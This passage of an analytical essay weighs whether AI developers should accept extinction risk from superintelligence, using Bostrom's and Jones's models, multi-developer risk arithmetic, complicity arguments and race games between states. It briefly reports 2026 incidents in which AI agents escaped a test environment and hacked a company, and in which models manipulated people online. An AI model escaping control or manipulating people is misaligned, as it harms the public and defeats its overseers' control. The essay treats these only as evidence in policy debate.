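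This is because utility has an upper limit when γ is above 1. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero. Americans' willingness to pay for safety suggests that they value a year of life at about $250,000, or six times the average person's yearly consumption, so he gives today's average American a utility of 6. With logarithmic utility, a tenfold rise in consumption increases this to 8.3, a 55-fold rise increases it to 10, and there is no upper limit. When γ is 2, utility equals 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's, so a tenfold rise increases utility only to 6.9, and it stays below 7 however much consumption grows.

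Infinite wealth is therefore a gain of 1 for someone who stands to lose 6, so the threshold formula gives 1/7, or about 14 percent. Ordinary growth of 2 percent a year would bring about half of that gain without AI. Only the other half can justify the risk, which lowers the threshold to the 7.1 percent in the table. People who already live well need more years of life more than they need extra goods, such as the fourth flat-screen TV Jones mentioned in his talk.

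Jones leans towards the more cautious values. He finds it unappealing that, with logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction, and economists often assume a γ above 1 for other reasons. He also points out that poor people could reasonably accept more risk than rich people, because extra consumption benefits them more.

The ceiling doesn't apply to longer lives. A person who avoids dying of cancer gains years of life, which is also what she would lose if AI killed her, so Jones describes the two as being in the same units. If AI halves the death rate and average life expectancy rises from 100 years to 200, the acceptable risk rises to 29 percent when γ is 2 and 26.5 percent when it is 3. Nearly all of this comes from the added years, since Jones's formula gives an acceptable risk of 25 to 26 percent with the halved death rate and no extra growth.

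Bostrom and Jones start from different questions but reach similar conclusions with their models. A 10 percent risk of extinction can be worth taking for a large medical gain. But if AI would only make people richer, and they are as risk-averse as Jones thinks likely, the risk isn't worth taking, as the airplane argument concludes, even though not building AI isn't safe either.

### People who do not exist yet

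Most of Bostrom's critics object first that he leaves out future generations. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, found the omission striking because Bostrom's earlier work helped persuade many people that the distant future matters enormously. Häggström calls the stated restriction to existing people a "deniability clause", which would let Bostrom promote a reckless conclusion and then disown it. In the LessWrong discussion, Oliver Habryka added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and nobody would be here now if any of them had done so and lost.

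Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more plausible view of ethics, though he does not accept it as the whole truth. He thinks it is worth knowing what each part implies. He also argued that governments come closer to serving their living citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, makes the related point that hardly anyone asks about effects over billions of years except in debates about AI.

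Barnett is right about that, but a person can reach a different answer from Bostrom's without caring about billions of years. Suppose that in an extinction each living person loses her own remaining years plus F years of other people's future lives, which she values like her own, and that those future people would live equally well with or without superintelligence. Launching is then better when (1 − p)(1,400 + F) exceeds 40 + F, so the threshold for p becomes 1,360/(1,400 + F).

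To lower the threshold to 10 percent, F must be about 12,200 years, or some 150 future lives of 80 years for each person now alive. Someone who cares mainly about her own family probably wouldn't count that many. But if superintelligence would add only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold is 20/(60 + F), and F needs to be only 140 years. Anyone who gives full weight to two future people would then refuse a 10 percent risk. The person-affecting view therefore matters much more if success would extend life modestly than if it would extend life vastly.

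Bostrom's timing model lets people wait while researchers make AI safer. A commenter on LessWrong added the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy for later generations. With an initial risk of 20 percent that fell by a tenth each year, this moved the best time to launch from 8 months away to 11 years away.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the acceptable risk, eventually to zero, if AI brings infinite wealth but does not lengthen lives. If AI also halves the death rate, more weight on the future can raise the acceptable risk above 90 percent, because all later generations would live longer too. But this result assumes that a society that refuses AI will never build it. If people could build it safely a few decades later, most of those future generations would get the longer lives anyway, and the present generation would have no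 reason to take the gamble on their behalf.

### One death for everyone

Both models treat a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Each individual's chance of dying is 10 percent either way. Jones rightly acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lead to lower cutoffs. If a tenth of humanity died, the survivors could mourn them, have children and rebuild, none of which is possible after extinction.

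Bostrom writes in a footnote that the catastrophe probability could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die at launch. In response, one LessWrong commenter proposed a deal in which 97 percent of people die now so that the other 3 percent can live for 1,400 years. In the simple model, this deal scores the same as a 97 percent chance of extinction with the same reward for success. Almost anyone would find the deal monstrous. The commenter argued that the gamble on extinction is even worse for someone who cares even slightly about later generations, because the deal at least leaves survivors.

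Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected results are identical. He added that the deal leaves some people with 1,400 years and others with none, and that some people care about unequal outcomes as well as unequal chances. Both replies give reasons to reject the deal without rejecting the gamble. They also mean that life expectancy alone can't settle the matter. And someone who launched a technology with a known 10 percent risk of killing everyone would be doing more than allowing it to advance.

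### What success would bring

Bostrom told the forum that he had picked the assumed 1,400-year lifespan "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate his point. With the smaller 20-year gain, the argument doesn't depend on near-immortality. But any average can hide a very unequal distribution. If only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. A commenter listed reasons to fear that the gains would be unequal, including the cost of treatments, control by elites and the exclusion of whole countries.

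Another assumption in the models is that refusing superintelligence means giving up the medical gains. Several commenters disagreed, and one argued that narrower AI systems could deliver very ambitious benefits without the autonomy and generality that make superintelligence dangerous. Bostrom's threshold falls in proportion to the chance that medicine would make the 1,400-year life possible without superintelligence, and in time for people now alive. A 50 percent chance would halve it, to just under 49 percent. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer, and one of his models includes a sharp drop in the death rate before the launch. But he doesn't estimate how likely such a drop is, and he notes that progress on aging has been slow so far.

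The calculation may also oversimplify the outcomes of failure. One commenter feared that a few powerful people could use an obedient AI to keep everyone else in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death. If so, the loss D would be larger than 40 years and the threshold would be lower. Bostrom notes, however, that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so the tolerable probability of getting its goals wrong could be higher than the tolerable probability of extinction.

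### One operation on eight billion patients

A surgeon needs the patient's agreement even when the operation is clearly in the patient's interest. Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent, and proposes that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doubts that they would. He thinks that if you asked ordinary people what risk of being killed by AI they would accept in return for living to 1,000, most would think the question was crazy and would not name even 1 percent.

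In the same discussion, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom's calculation leaves out the patient's preferences entirely. People want their children to live happily and the world to continue, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom responded that in the surgery comparison the patient makes the final decision, and a doctor can explain the trade-offs without deciding for him. This fairly describes what the paper does, but it leaves open who would speak for the patient, who in this comparison represents everyone.

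The difficulty is worse because people's medical situations differ. With the 20-year gain, equal quality of life and no discounting, a woman of 85 with five years left would accept a risk of up to 20/25, or 80 percent, while a child with 75 years left would accept only 20/95, or 21 percent. Bostrom recognizes the conflict and thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would on balance favour an earlier launch, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. In ordinary medicine the woman could have the operation while the child waited, but the same decision about superintelligence would apply to both.

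### A patient who can say no

The surgery comparison has a much more realistic baseline than the airplane or the revolver, but it still assumes that one person decides: if the patient refuses, no operation takes place. Bostrom admits that he has discussed the timing of superintelligence "as if the world had a knob", although nobody has full control over it and attempts to impose a pause could backfire. He says no particular policy follows from his models. Jones sets aside how anyone could shut AI down, though he mentioned race dynamics in his 2025 talk.

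Häggström's vote has the same gap, because a majority of the world could vote no and still have no means of stopping the companies and governments that disagreed. Bostrom's model compares launching superintelligence with a world without it. A developer who accepts every objection to the model and therefore stops work does not bring about that world, because its competitors are still free to build superintelligence.

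## What happens when one developer refuses and the others continue

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne explain in *AI Survival Stories* why an AI company's competitors would keep going if it stopped. Each developer could gain enormous rewards, while the danger is shared by the whole world. The effect of one company stopping while the others remain free to continue therefore depends mostly on what the others do next.

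### Adding up the risk from several developers

Suppose that several developers are trying to build an AI system capable of causing a catastrophe, and that whoever gets there first settles what happens. Developer i gets there first with probability wᵢ (its share) and causes a catastrophe with probability rᵢ if it does. The total catastrophe probability is then

p = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ.

Take an invented example with three companies. A careful company has a 40 percent chance of being first and would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 8 percent. Its two rivals have shares of 35 and 25 percent, and the risk from each is 12 percent. The total is

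0.40 × 8% + 0.35 × 12% + 0.25 × 12% = 3.2% + 4.2% + 3.0% = 10.4%.

A careful company that quits rather than gamble with people's lives can increase the risk to them. If its rivals take over its whole share, one of them is certain to be first, and the total risk rises to 12 percent. Someone who thinks like an airline passenger might expect quitting to remove the company's own 3.2 points, which would be correct if nobody else ever built the system it would have built.

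The rivals might also behave differently after a strong competitor leaves. With less pressure, they could test each system for longer before starting the next. If that lowers their risk from 12 to 10 percent, the total risk is 10 percent, slightly less than when all three companies were working.

The break-even point is 10.4 percent, so the careful company's exit helps only if it lowers the rivals' risk by more than 1.6 points. For the general case, let w be the careful company's share, c its risk, and R the average risk of its rivals while it stays. The total while it stays is wc + (1 − w)R, which equals R − w(R − c). If it leaves and the rivals take its share, the total is simply their new average risk. Leaving is therefore better when their average risk falls by more than

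w(R − c),

the company's share multiplied by its safety advantage.

If a company had only a 10 percent share and the same 4-point safety advantage, its exit would need to lower the others' risk by 0.4 points to be worthwhile. The same is true of a company with a 40 percent share whose real advantage is 1 point. If a company is no safer than its rivals, any easing of the race would make its exit worthwhile. With the same advantage, a bigger company's exit would need to lower the others' risk by more, though it would probably also do more to ease the race.

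### "If we stop, someone worse will do it"

Smith thinks the AI companies continue mainly because of this argument, more than any hope of living forever. He writes that people at Anthropic and OpenAI believe that if they don't build superintelligence, Elon Musk or the Chinese Communist Party will.

Anthropic has already changed its policy because of this argument. It had pledged not to train any model unless it could first guarantee that its safeguards were adequate, but it dropped the pledge in February 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors went ahead. In Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, uses similar reasoning to rule out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause".

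Some people's whole case for building superintelligence depends on this argument. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained why he was joining Anthropic to help write the document describing how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He does not think the medical and economic benefits currently justify that risk, probably not even for someone entirely selfish, who would do better to wait a few years for safer methods. The only viable justification he sees is that someone else may build superintelligence anyway.

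Anyone who uses the argument to defend staying assumes that rivals would quickly take the company's place, that they would be less careful, and that the company isn't speeding up the race by taking part.

### How quickly rivals would take over

If Anthropic had closed in September 2026, OpenAI could have continued without having to catch up. An unreleased OpenAI model had just solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, also reports that on August 28 OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its best public model. Both companies had paused some training that summer to investigate unauthorized actions by their models, so a developer can stop temporarily, but neither company stopped permanently.

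Developers further behind can also follow quickly. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give several reasons why a lead in AI is hard to keep. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means AI at least as capable as the best humans at every kind of thinking.) Extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so advancing the frontier is harder than catching up with it. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a leader's model, a technique called distillation. Or a state could steal the leader's model. Most experts place AI companies at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale, where level 5 means a company can withstand a determined operation by a well-resourced state.

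A lead might last much longer if AI systems began to improve themselves rapidly, because a small head start could grow into a large one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this could happen but think it would also make the leader more likely to lose control of its systems.

Followers who catch up by distillation or theft need a leader to copy. If the only company at the frontier left, its followers would have to make the next advances themselves, and a gap that looked like a few months' work might take much longer to close. A sole leader therefore has more power to slow AI development than the usual argument suggests, though one of two companies at a similar level has much less.

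A company's exit can also lower the risk over a given period if its rivals do not take over its whole share in that time. In the invented example, the rivals contribute 7.2 points and would add another 4.8 if they took over the careful company's entire share. Leaving lowers the total as long as they take over less than two thirds of that share in the period, even if they are no more careful than before. Over a century they would almost certainly take over all of it. Over five years they might not, but taking over two thirds does not look difficult when another company is already training more powerful models.

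### Whether the rivals are less careful

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that its staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) finds the same belief at all the American companies. Each thinks it is the only one that would use the technology morally, though at most one of them can be right.

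A mistake about this is dangerous. Suppose all three companies in the example have a risk of 12 percent, but each puts its own at 8. Each calculates that its exit would raise the total risk, so all three stay. In fact, the total would be no higher if any one of them left, and it would be lower if the exit eased the race even slightly.

There is some evidence that the companies differ. Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, said that many people at OpenAI had not "deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while people at Anthropic understood them well. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026) he added that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. Carlsmith feels more comfortable working at Anthropic than he would at some of the other companies because of its attitude to safety.

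All of this concerns attitudes, but the formula depends on the probability of catastrophe. OpenAI had the worse incident in 2026, when hundreds of its agents (AI systems that act on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. But Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, thinks Anthropic avoided an equally severe incident partly by luck.

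Neither company knows how to make a superintelligence safe. Hubinger admitted this about Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". A difference as large as the one between 8 and 12 percent is hard to defend if nobody knows how to solve the main problem, though a careful company might notice warning signs and act on them sooner.

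Staying in the race can also make a company less careful. Benton writes that competition pushes every leading developer to spend too little on safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. Anthropic's abandoned pledge is an example. A company that stays because it is safer than its rivals may have to become more like them to keep up, and would then lose the safety advantage that justified staying.

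### Whether staying speeds up the race

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write mainly about states, but their account of how racing increases the danger applies to companies too. If racing makes AI development twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study systems at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. They will have done less safety research by the time AI reaches any given dangerous level, even though AI progress also gives them better tools.

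Racing also makes much of that research less useful. Safety researchers put a lot of effort into testing models for dangerous abilities and hidden goals. A bad result helps only if somebody can stop the model's development or release, an ability that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, following Carlsmith, call "capability restraint". A company that believes it must keep going will do so even after a test reveals the danger.

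Supporters of racing often picture the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from that game and lower two of its payoffs. The table shows one side's payoffs, and only their ranking matters.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
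| You hold back | 3 | 0 |
| You race | 4, lowered to 3 | 2, lowered to 1 |

They lower the payoff for a mutual race because of the greater risk of catastrophe, and the payoff for racing alone because the winner may not get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

That is strictly correct, but only just. With the lowered numbers, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and still better if the rival races, so a state that was unsure about its rival would race. That would change only if the payoff for a mutual race fell below zero, meaning that a state would rather be at its rival's mercy than take the extra risk of extinction. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention this possibility in a footnote and set it aside. It deserves more attention, because anyone who believes the risk of extinction is 10 percent could easily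 have that preference.

Their stronger point is that a rival's choice isn't fixed. A country that races convinces its rival that holding back would be foolish, so believing in a race can start one. They don't say what to do about a rival who is certain to race, because they don't think any rival is. In 2025 they saw no full race to AGI yet, since governments were investing little in the most advanced systems. They also cited a study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh that found no support in China's public rhetoric or known investment for the claim that China was racing. By September 2026 Bessent was treating China's refusal to pause as a certainty. Coxon described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia within the industry about China and OpenAI.

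It is much harder to say how far a single company speeds up the others. Carlsmith grants that Anthropic's researchers have accelerated AI in the past, including through the work of its head, Dario Amodei, on early GPT models. He also reports some evidence that early investors believed Anthropic had committed not to push the frontier forward. He still thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, and he feels worse about the future when he imagines the AI industry without it.

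Carlsmith cautions that this thought experiment also requires imagining what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. Some might be working for other AI companies, but others might be doing safety research at universities or advising governments. Ignoring these alternatives makes the company look more valuable than it is.

In the invented example, the careful company's exit would have to lower its rivals' risk by about 13 percent, from 12 points to 10.4. That is a lot to expect from one competitor leaving when the remaining companies still worry about each other and China. But if the company's safety advantage is really 1 point, not 4, a reduction of about 3 percent is enough. The case for staying therefore depends heavily on the company's opinion of its own safety, which it has strong reason to exaggerate.

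### When the first system does not settle the matter

The replacement argument also depends on the assumption, built into the formula, that only the first dangerous system counts. This would be reasonable if the first developer gained a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to control everyone else and so prevent them from building dangerous systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that a slight lead would give anyone that much power. They also point out that a developer whose first AGI is harmless may still lose control of a later one.

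If the followers arrive soon after the leader, each developer adds its own risk. Suppose all three companies in the example eventually build dangerous systems, and the three risks are independent. The chance of escaping all of them is 0.92 × 0.88 × 0.88, or about 71 percent, so the total risk is 29 percent. Without the careful company, the chance is 0.88 × 0.88, or about 77 percent, and the total risk is 23 percent. Its exit lowers the total risk by about 6 percentage points, even if its rivals change nothing.

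The closer a company's rivals are, the sooner they would replace it if it stopped developing AI, but the less it matters which of them builds the technology first. A company that cites close rivals as its reason to continue would therefore need to show that its own presence makes the rivals' systems less dangerous.

One developer could lower the risk from every developer, including those that arrive later. Carlsmith mentions sharing safety research, publishing demonstrations of alarming behaviour in AI models, and supporting good regulation. But he is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic to do such things at a crippling cost to its business.

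### Whether a small effect excuses taking part

Any one of the thousands of AI researchers has only a tiny effect on the total risk. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that many researchers believed both that they were helping to cause a disaster and that others would continue if they quit, so they all thought they "might as well keep going".

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined excuses of this kind in a 1975 essay, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". He begins with a scientist who takes a job improving chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do the work, someone else will.

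People often combine this excuse with the claim that their own contribution is too small to matter. Glover answers that claim with a story about a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit took one villager's bowl, each would plainly have harmed somebody, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. No villager can notice the loss of one bean, but they all go just as hungry as if each bandit had taken a whole bowl. Glover concludes that a share of a harm counts as harm even when nobody could notice that share alone.

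Derek Parfit made the related point in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a tiny chance of harm matters when it affects enough people. If a researcher's work raised the probability of human extinction by one in a million, it would add 8,000 expected deaths among the eight billion people now alive. A safety researcher who lowered the probability by the same amount would prevent as many expected deaths, so having only a small effect is no reason to stop trying to help.

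The excuse that someone else would do it is harder to answer, because the person who uses it may really make no difference. Parfit considered two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made the man's death more certain, yet it would be absurd to say that nobody did anything wrong. Parfit's solution is that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. The same could be true of AI companies that together cause a catastrophe none of them could have prevented alone.

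Parfit's reasoning supports blaming the companies as a group. It doesn't show that the careful company should leave, because the two killers in his example were equally dangerous and the AI companies may not be. Bernard Williams had described a closer case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, can have a job in a weapons laboratory. He objects to such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research much more zealously. Williams did not deny that George could slow the research by accepting, but he thought this was not enough to settle the question, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

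The effect of taking part, meaning the difference it makes to what happens, is therefore separate from complicity. Complicity means knowingly contributing to a wrong that others also commit, and a person can do that without making any difference. A getaway driver who takes the job because the gang's second choice drives recklessly may well save a pedestrian's life, but he is still complicit in the bank robbery.

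If imposing a 10 percent risk of extinction on people without their consent wrongs them, then a careful company wrongs them too, whatever its rivals would have done. However, the people in danger care more about their chance of surviving than about who is to blame. In the example, a company that quits to avoid complicity leaves them worse off, because its exit raises the total risk from 10.4 to 12 percent. Complicity is a strong reason to leave when the company's effect on the total risk is small or doubtful, but a much weaker one when leaving would clearly put everyone in greater danger.

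An excuse that depends on a rival should also stop applying when the rival gives up. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* discusses the physicist Leo Szilard, who worked from 1935 to 1942 to get atomic bomb research started because he feared that Nazi Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb programme, and the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Nearly all of his colleagues stayed and finished the bomb.

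### The dispute over leaving in autumn 2026

Coxon's first reason for resigning was that he didn't want to be complicit. "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," he said, according to International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He also hoped to have an effect. Khaleej Times' *'Gambling with our lives': Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon quits over AI fears* (2026) reports that his public statement ended by asking researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions. One resignation hardly slows a company of Anthropic's size, but his had far more effect as a public warning, and two senior colleagues publicly supported much of it.

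Those colleagues, Hubinger and Samuel Marks, stayed at Anthropic. Marks, who leads its work on overseeing what AI models are thinking, wrote that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, and that they continue because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Commercial pressure isn't part of the replacement argument, and a company that would continue for the money even if every rival stopped can't honestly use its rivals as an excuse.

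A month later, Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the leading companies. He acknowledged real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies is not doing enough to slow the race, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also quoted Coxon's description of an "atmosphere of almost resignation" in which people accept the race and try to make their own work as safe as possible.

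Whether someone should leave depends largely on their job. Coxon worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data, and such work makes a company's models more capable. At the careful company in the example, it might raise the company's share by one point at its rivals' expense. The total risk would then fall by only 0.04 points, and it would rise instead if the extra competition raised the rivals' risk by even 0.07 points. Because the margin is so small, defending capability research on these grounds requires great confidence in one's employer.

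The case for safety research is stronger. If it lowered the careful company's risk from 8 to 7 percent, the total risk would fall by 0.4 points. The same improvement at the rival with a 35 percent share would lower the total by 0.35 points, so a safety researcher can be useful without working for the most responsible company. But if Bengio is right that safety work helps companies ship their models, it may also speed up the race. If the rivals' risk rose by two thirds of a point as a result, that would cancel the 0.4-point reduction.

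The largest gain in the example comes from research that everyone uses. A method that lowered the risk from all three companies by one point would lower the total by one point. People can do some of this work outside the companies. Benton left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that evaluates the safety of AI companies' systems. Bengio wants people to join efforts like LawZero, his nonprofit, which aims to build AI that is safe by design and has just received commitments of more than $200 million from Canada and Germany. But outsiders can't always study the most powerful models, and a company may ignore a method that would slow it down. Some people therefore need to work inside the companies, but nearly everyone who wants to stay can claim to be one of them.

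Money makes that claim harder to trust. Employees with shares in an AI company could lose a fortune if it dropped out of the race. Carlsmith admits that this could distort his judgment, though he decided not to refuse shares altogether. In a comment on his post, another Anthropic employee argued that friends and colleagues distort people's views far more than shares do, which may be true but is not very reassuring. Coxon left Anthropic after four months, giving up shares he would have owned two months later, but he still has shares in OpenAI. Bengio also has an interest, since he is recruiting.

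Carlsmith considers a more principled objection to staying, that perhaps each developer should act as it would want all developers to act, which would mean stopping. He replies that some of the others seem determined to continue whatever anyone else does, so a company can't influence them by setting an example. This is a fair reply about those developers, but it is less convincing about the ones who say that they, too, are continuing only because of their rivals.

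He does not think that staying is right under all conditions. He writes that a time may come when Anthropic should drop out alone and devote itself to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. By the break-even formula, Anthropic should leave once its safety advantage has shrunk enough, or its influence on the race has grown enough, that its exit would lower the total risk. The company would recognize that moment more easily if it had said beforehand what evidence would make it leave. Its old pledge did something like this, but Anthropic gave it up when competition made it hard to keep.

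If a company continues only because its rivals would, it has a duty to support rules that would bind them all. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accuses technology companies of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require. But those safeguards bind only OpenAI, while a law requiring audits would also have applied to less careful competitors.

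## When refusing together is possible

A company that quits may only be replaced by a less careful rival. If everyone able to build dangerous AI stopped or slowed down together, no rival would be left to take over. Harris had this kind of joint refusal in mind when he cited the nuclear test ban treaty. Whether companies or states would agree to it and comply depends on what each could gain by cheating and how dangerous each thinks the technology is.

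### A game with two states

A hypothetical game shows how these two things combine. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence or stop. If both stop, each gets 0. If only one builds, it gets 10 for its lead and the other gets −15 for being left behind. If both build, each has an even chance of leading or being left behind, so each state's expected payoff is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5.

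Building can also cause a catastrophe, with a probability of 10 percent if one state builds and 20 percent if both do. A catastrophe costs each state C, whoever caused it. One state's payoffs are then:

| | Rival stops | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| You stop | 0 | −15 − 0.1C |
| You build | 10 − 0.1C | −2.5 − 0.2C |

If the rival stops, building is better when 10 − 0.1C > 0, that is, when C < 100. If the rival builds, building is better when −2.5 − 0.2C > −15 − 0.1C, that is, when C < 125. The next table gives the payoffs for three values of C.

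| Outcome for one state | C = 50 | C = 110 | C = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 5 | −1 | −5 |
| It stops alone | −20 | −26 | −30 |
| Both build | −12.5 | −24.5 | −32.5 |

When C is 50, each state does best by building, whatever its rival does. Both therefore build and get −12.5, although both would prefer stopping together and getting 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma, as is every case where C is below 100. Trust doesn't help, because a state would still build even if it were certain its rival would stop. The states need an agreement that penalizes cheating.

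When C is between 100 and 125, each state prefers to stop if the other stops and to build if the other builds. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them could leave and catch a hare alone. A joint stop is now stable if both states expect it, and so is a race. When C is 110, a state should stop if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to stop.

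Above 125, a state does best to stop even if its rival builds, because it would rather fall behind than add another 10 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. It can therefore stop without a treaty and without trusting its rival.

The stag hunt covers a narrow range only because of the numbers chosen. If the loss from being left behind were 30 instead of 15, the range would run from 100 to 200. The more states fear falling behind, the more often their choice depends on whether they trust each other.

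The game leaves out benefits that both states would get no matter who built the technology, such as cures for diseases. If a race would bring each state more than 2.5 + 0.2C in such benefits, it would be better than a joint stop, and the question would again be whether AI is more like surgery than a dangerous flight.

### How beliefs about the risk change the game

A state that doubts the danger acts as if C, the loss from a catastrophe, were small, because only C multiplied by the probability matters. Suppose C is 200 and each builder adds the same risk. Both states will build if they put that risk below 5 percent, and both will stop if they put it above 6.25 percent. If both governments' estimates rose as much as the median answer in AI Impacts' survey, which doubled from 5 to 10 percent between 2023 and 2024, this race would end without a treaty.

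If a government thought extinction was a thousand times as bad as leading is good, C would be 10,000. Such a government would build whatever its rival did only if it put the added risk below 0.1 percent. A government that keeps racing therefore thinks the risk is tiny, cares much less about extinction than most people would expect, or has never made the comparison.

Two governments may also disagree about C. If one acts as if C were 150 and the other as if it were 50, the first stops and the second builds. The worried government then has reason to convince its rival of the danger. But the rival knows that a government in a prisoner's dilemma would also gain by exaggerating the danger, because it wants the other side to stop while it builds. Evidence that both can check, such as a published account of an AI system escaping its developer's control, should therefore persuade a rival far more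 than a warning.

### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, called for a ban on superintelligence until the public supports building it and scientists broadly agree that this can be done safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. It cited the Chinese company Alibaba, which planned to spend more than 53 billion dollars pursuing superintelligence.

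Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, answer this objection with a model in which a moratorium can be in each state's own interest. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute. A state that wins the race safely gets a payoff of 1, and a state that loses safely gets 1 − W. The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 (losing is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything). In a catastrophe, both states get −C, so a C of 3 means the catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.

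Each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, while one that pauses and wins causes none. The 15 percent is a judgment based on expert surveys, none of which reported that figure. Racing also makes a state more likely to win, by an amount that depends on how uncertain the technology is.

For two evenly matched states, the model's formulas give these thresholds for C:

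| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
| Winner's advantage of 0.7, low uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a stag hunt. A smaller prize makes pausing easier. Greater uncertainty also makes it easier, because a state that skimps on safety is then less sure of winning.

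These thresholds are lower than those in the invented game, where a catastrophe had to be 10 to 12.5 times as bad as leading was good. One reason is that "pause" means something milder here. A state that pauses can still win, and if both pause, one of them eventually builds a perfectly safe superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues are therefore modelling a delay that solves the safety problem. If pausing slowed a state just as much but left some risk, C would have to be higher to justify it.

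In the model, a state with a comfortable lead pauses at a lower C than its rival. Suppose the leader has an 88 percent chance of winning when both states make the same choice, the winner takes all and uncertainty is low. The leader pauses even against a racing rival once C is above about 1.4, because it will probably win anyway. The state behind keeps racing until C reaches about 3.6, since cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Above 3.6 both pause, and neither needs to trust the other. The leader has less to lose by slowing down, and its main difficulty is persuading the state behind to do the same.

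Roussel and colleagues admit that the range in which a moratorium is rational now appears limited, but argue that it is growing because governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite public letters, polls, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI safety and the safety institutes that several countries founded. This evidence shows that concern has spread. But President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so governments do not become steadily more cautious.

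They also acknowledge that real states are not single people who decide once. An American president faces an election every four years, and a race could continue after the first superintelligence appears. They expect that more competitors would make a moratorium harder to sustain. Their model also assumes that both states know the true value of C, which removes the disagreement that makes real negotiations difficult. A moratorium that serves both states' interests might still fail because neither can check that the other is complying.

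### Cheating and how to detect it

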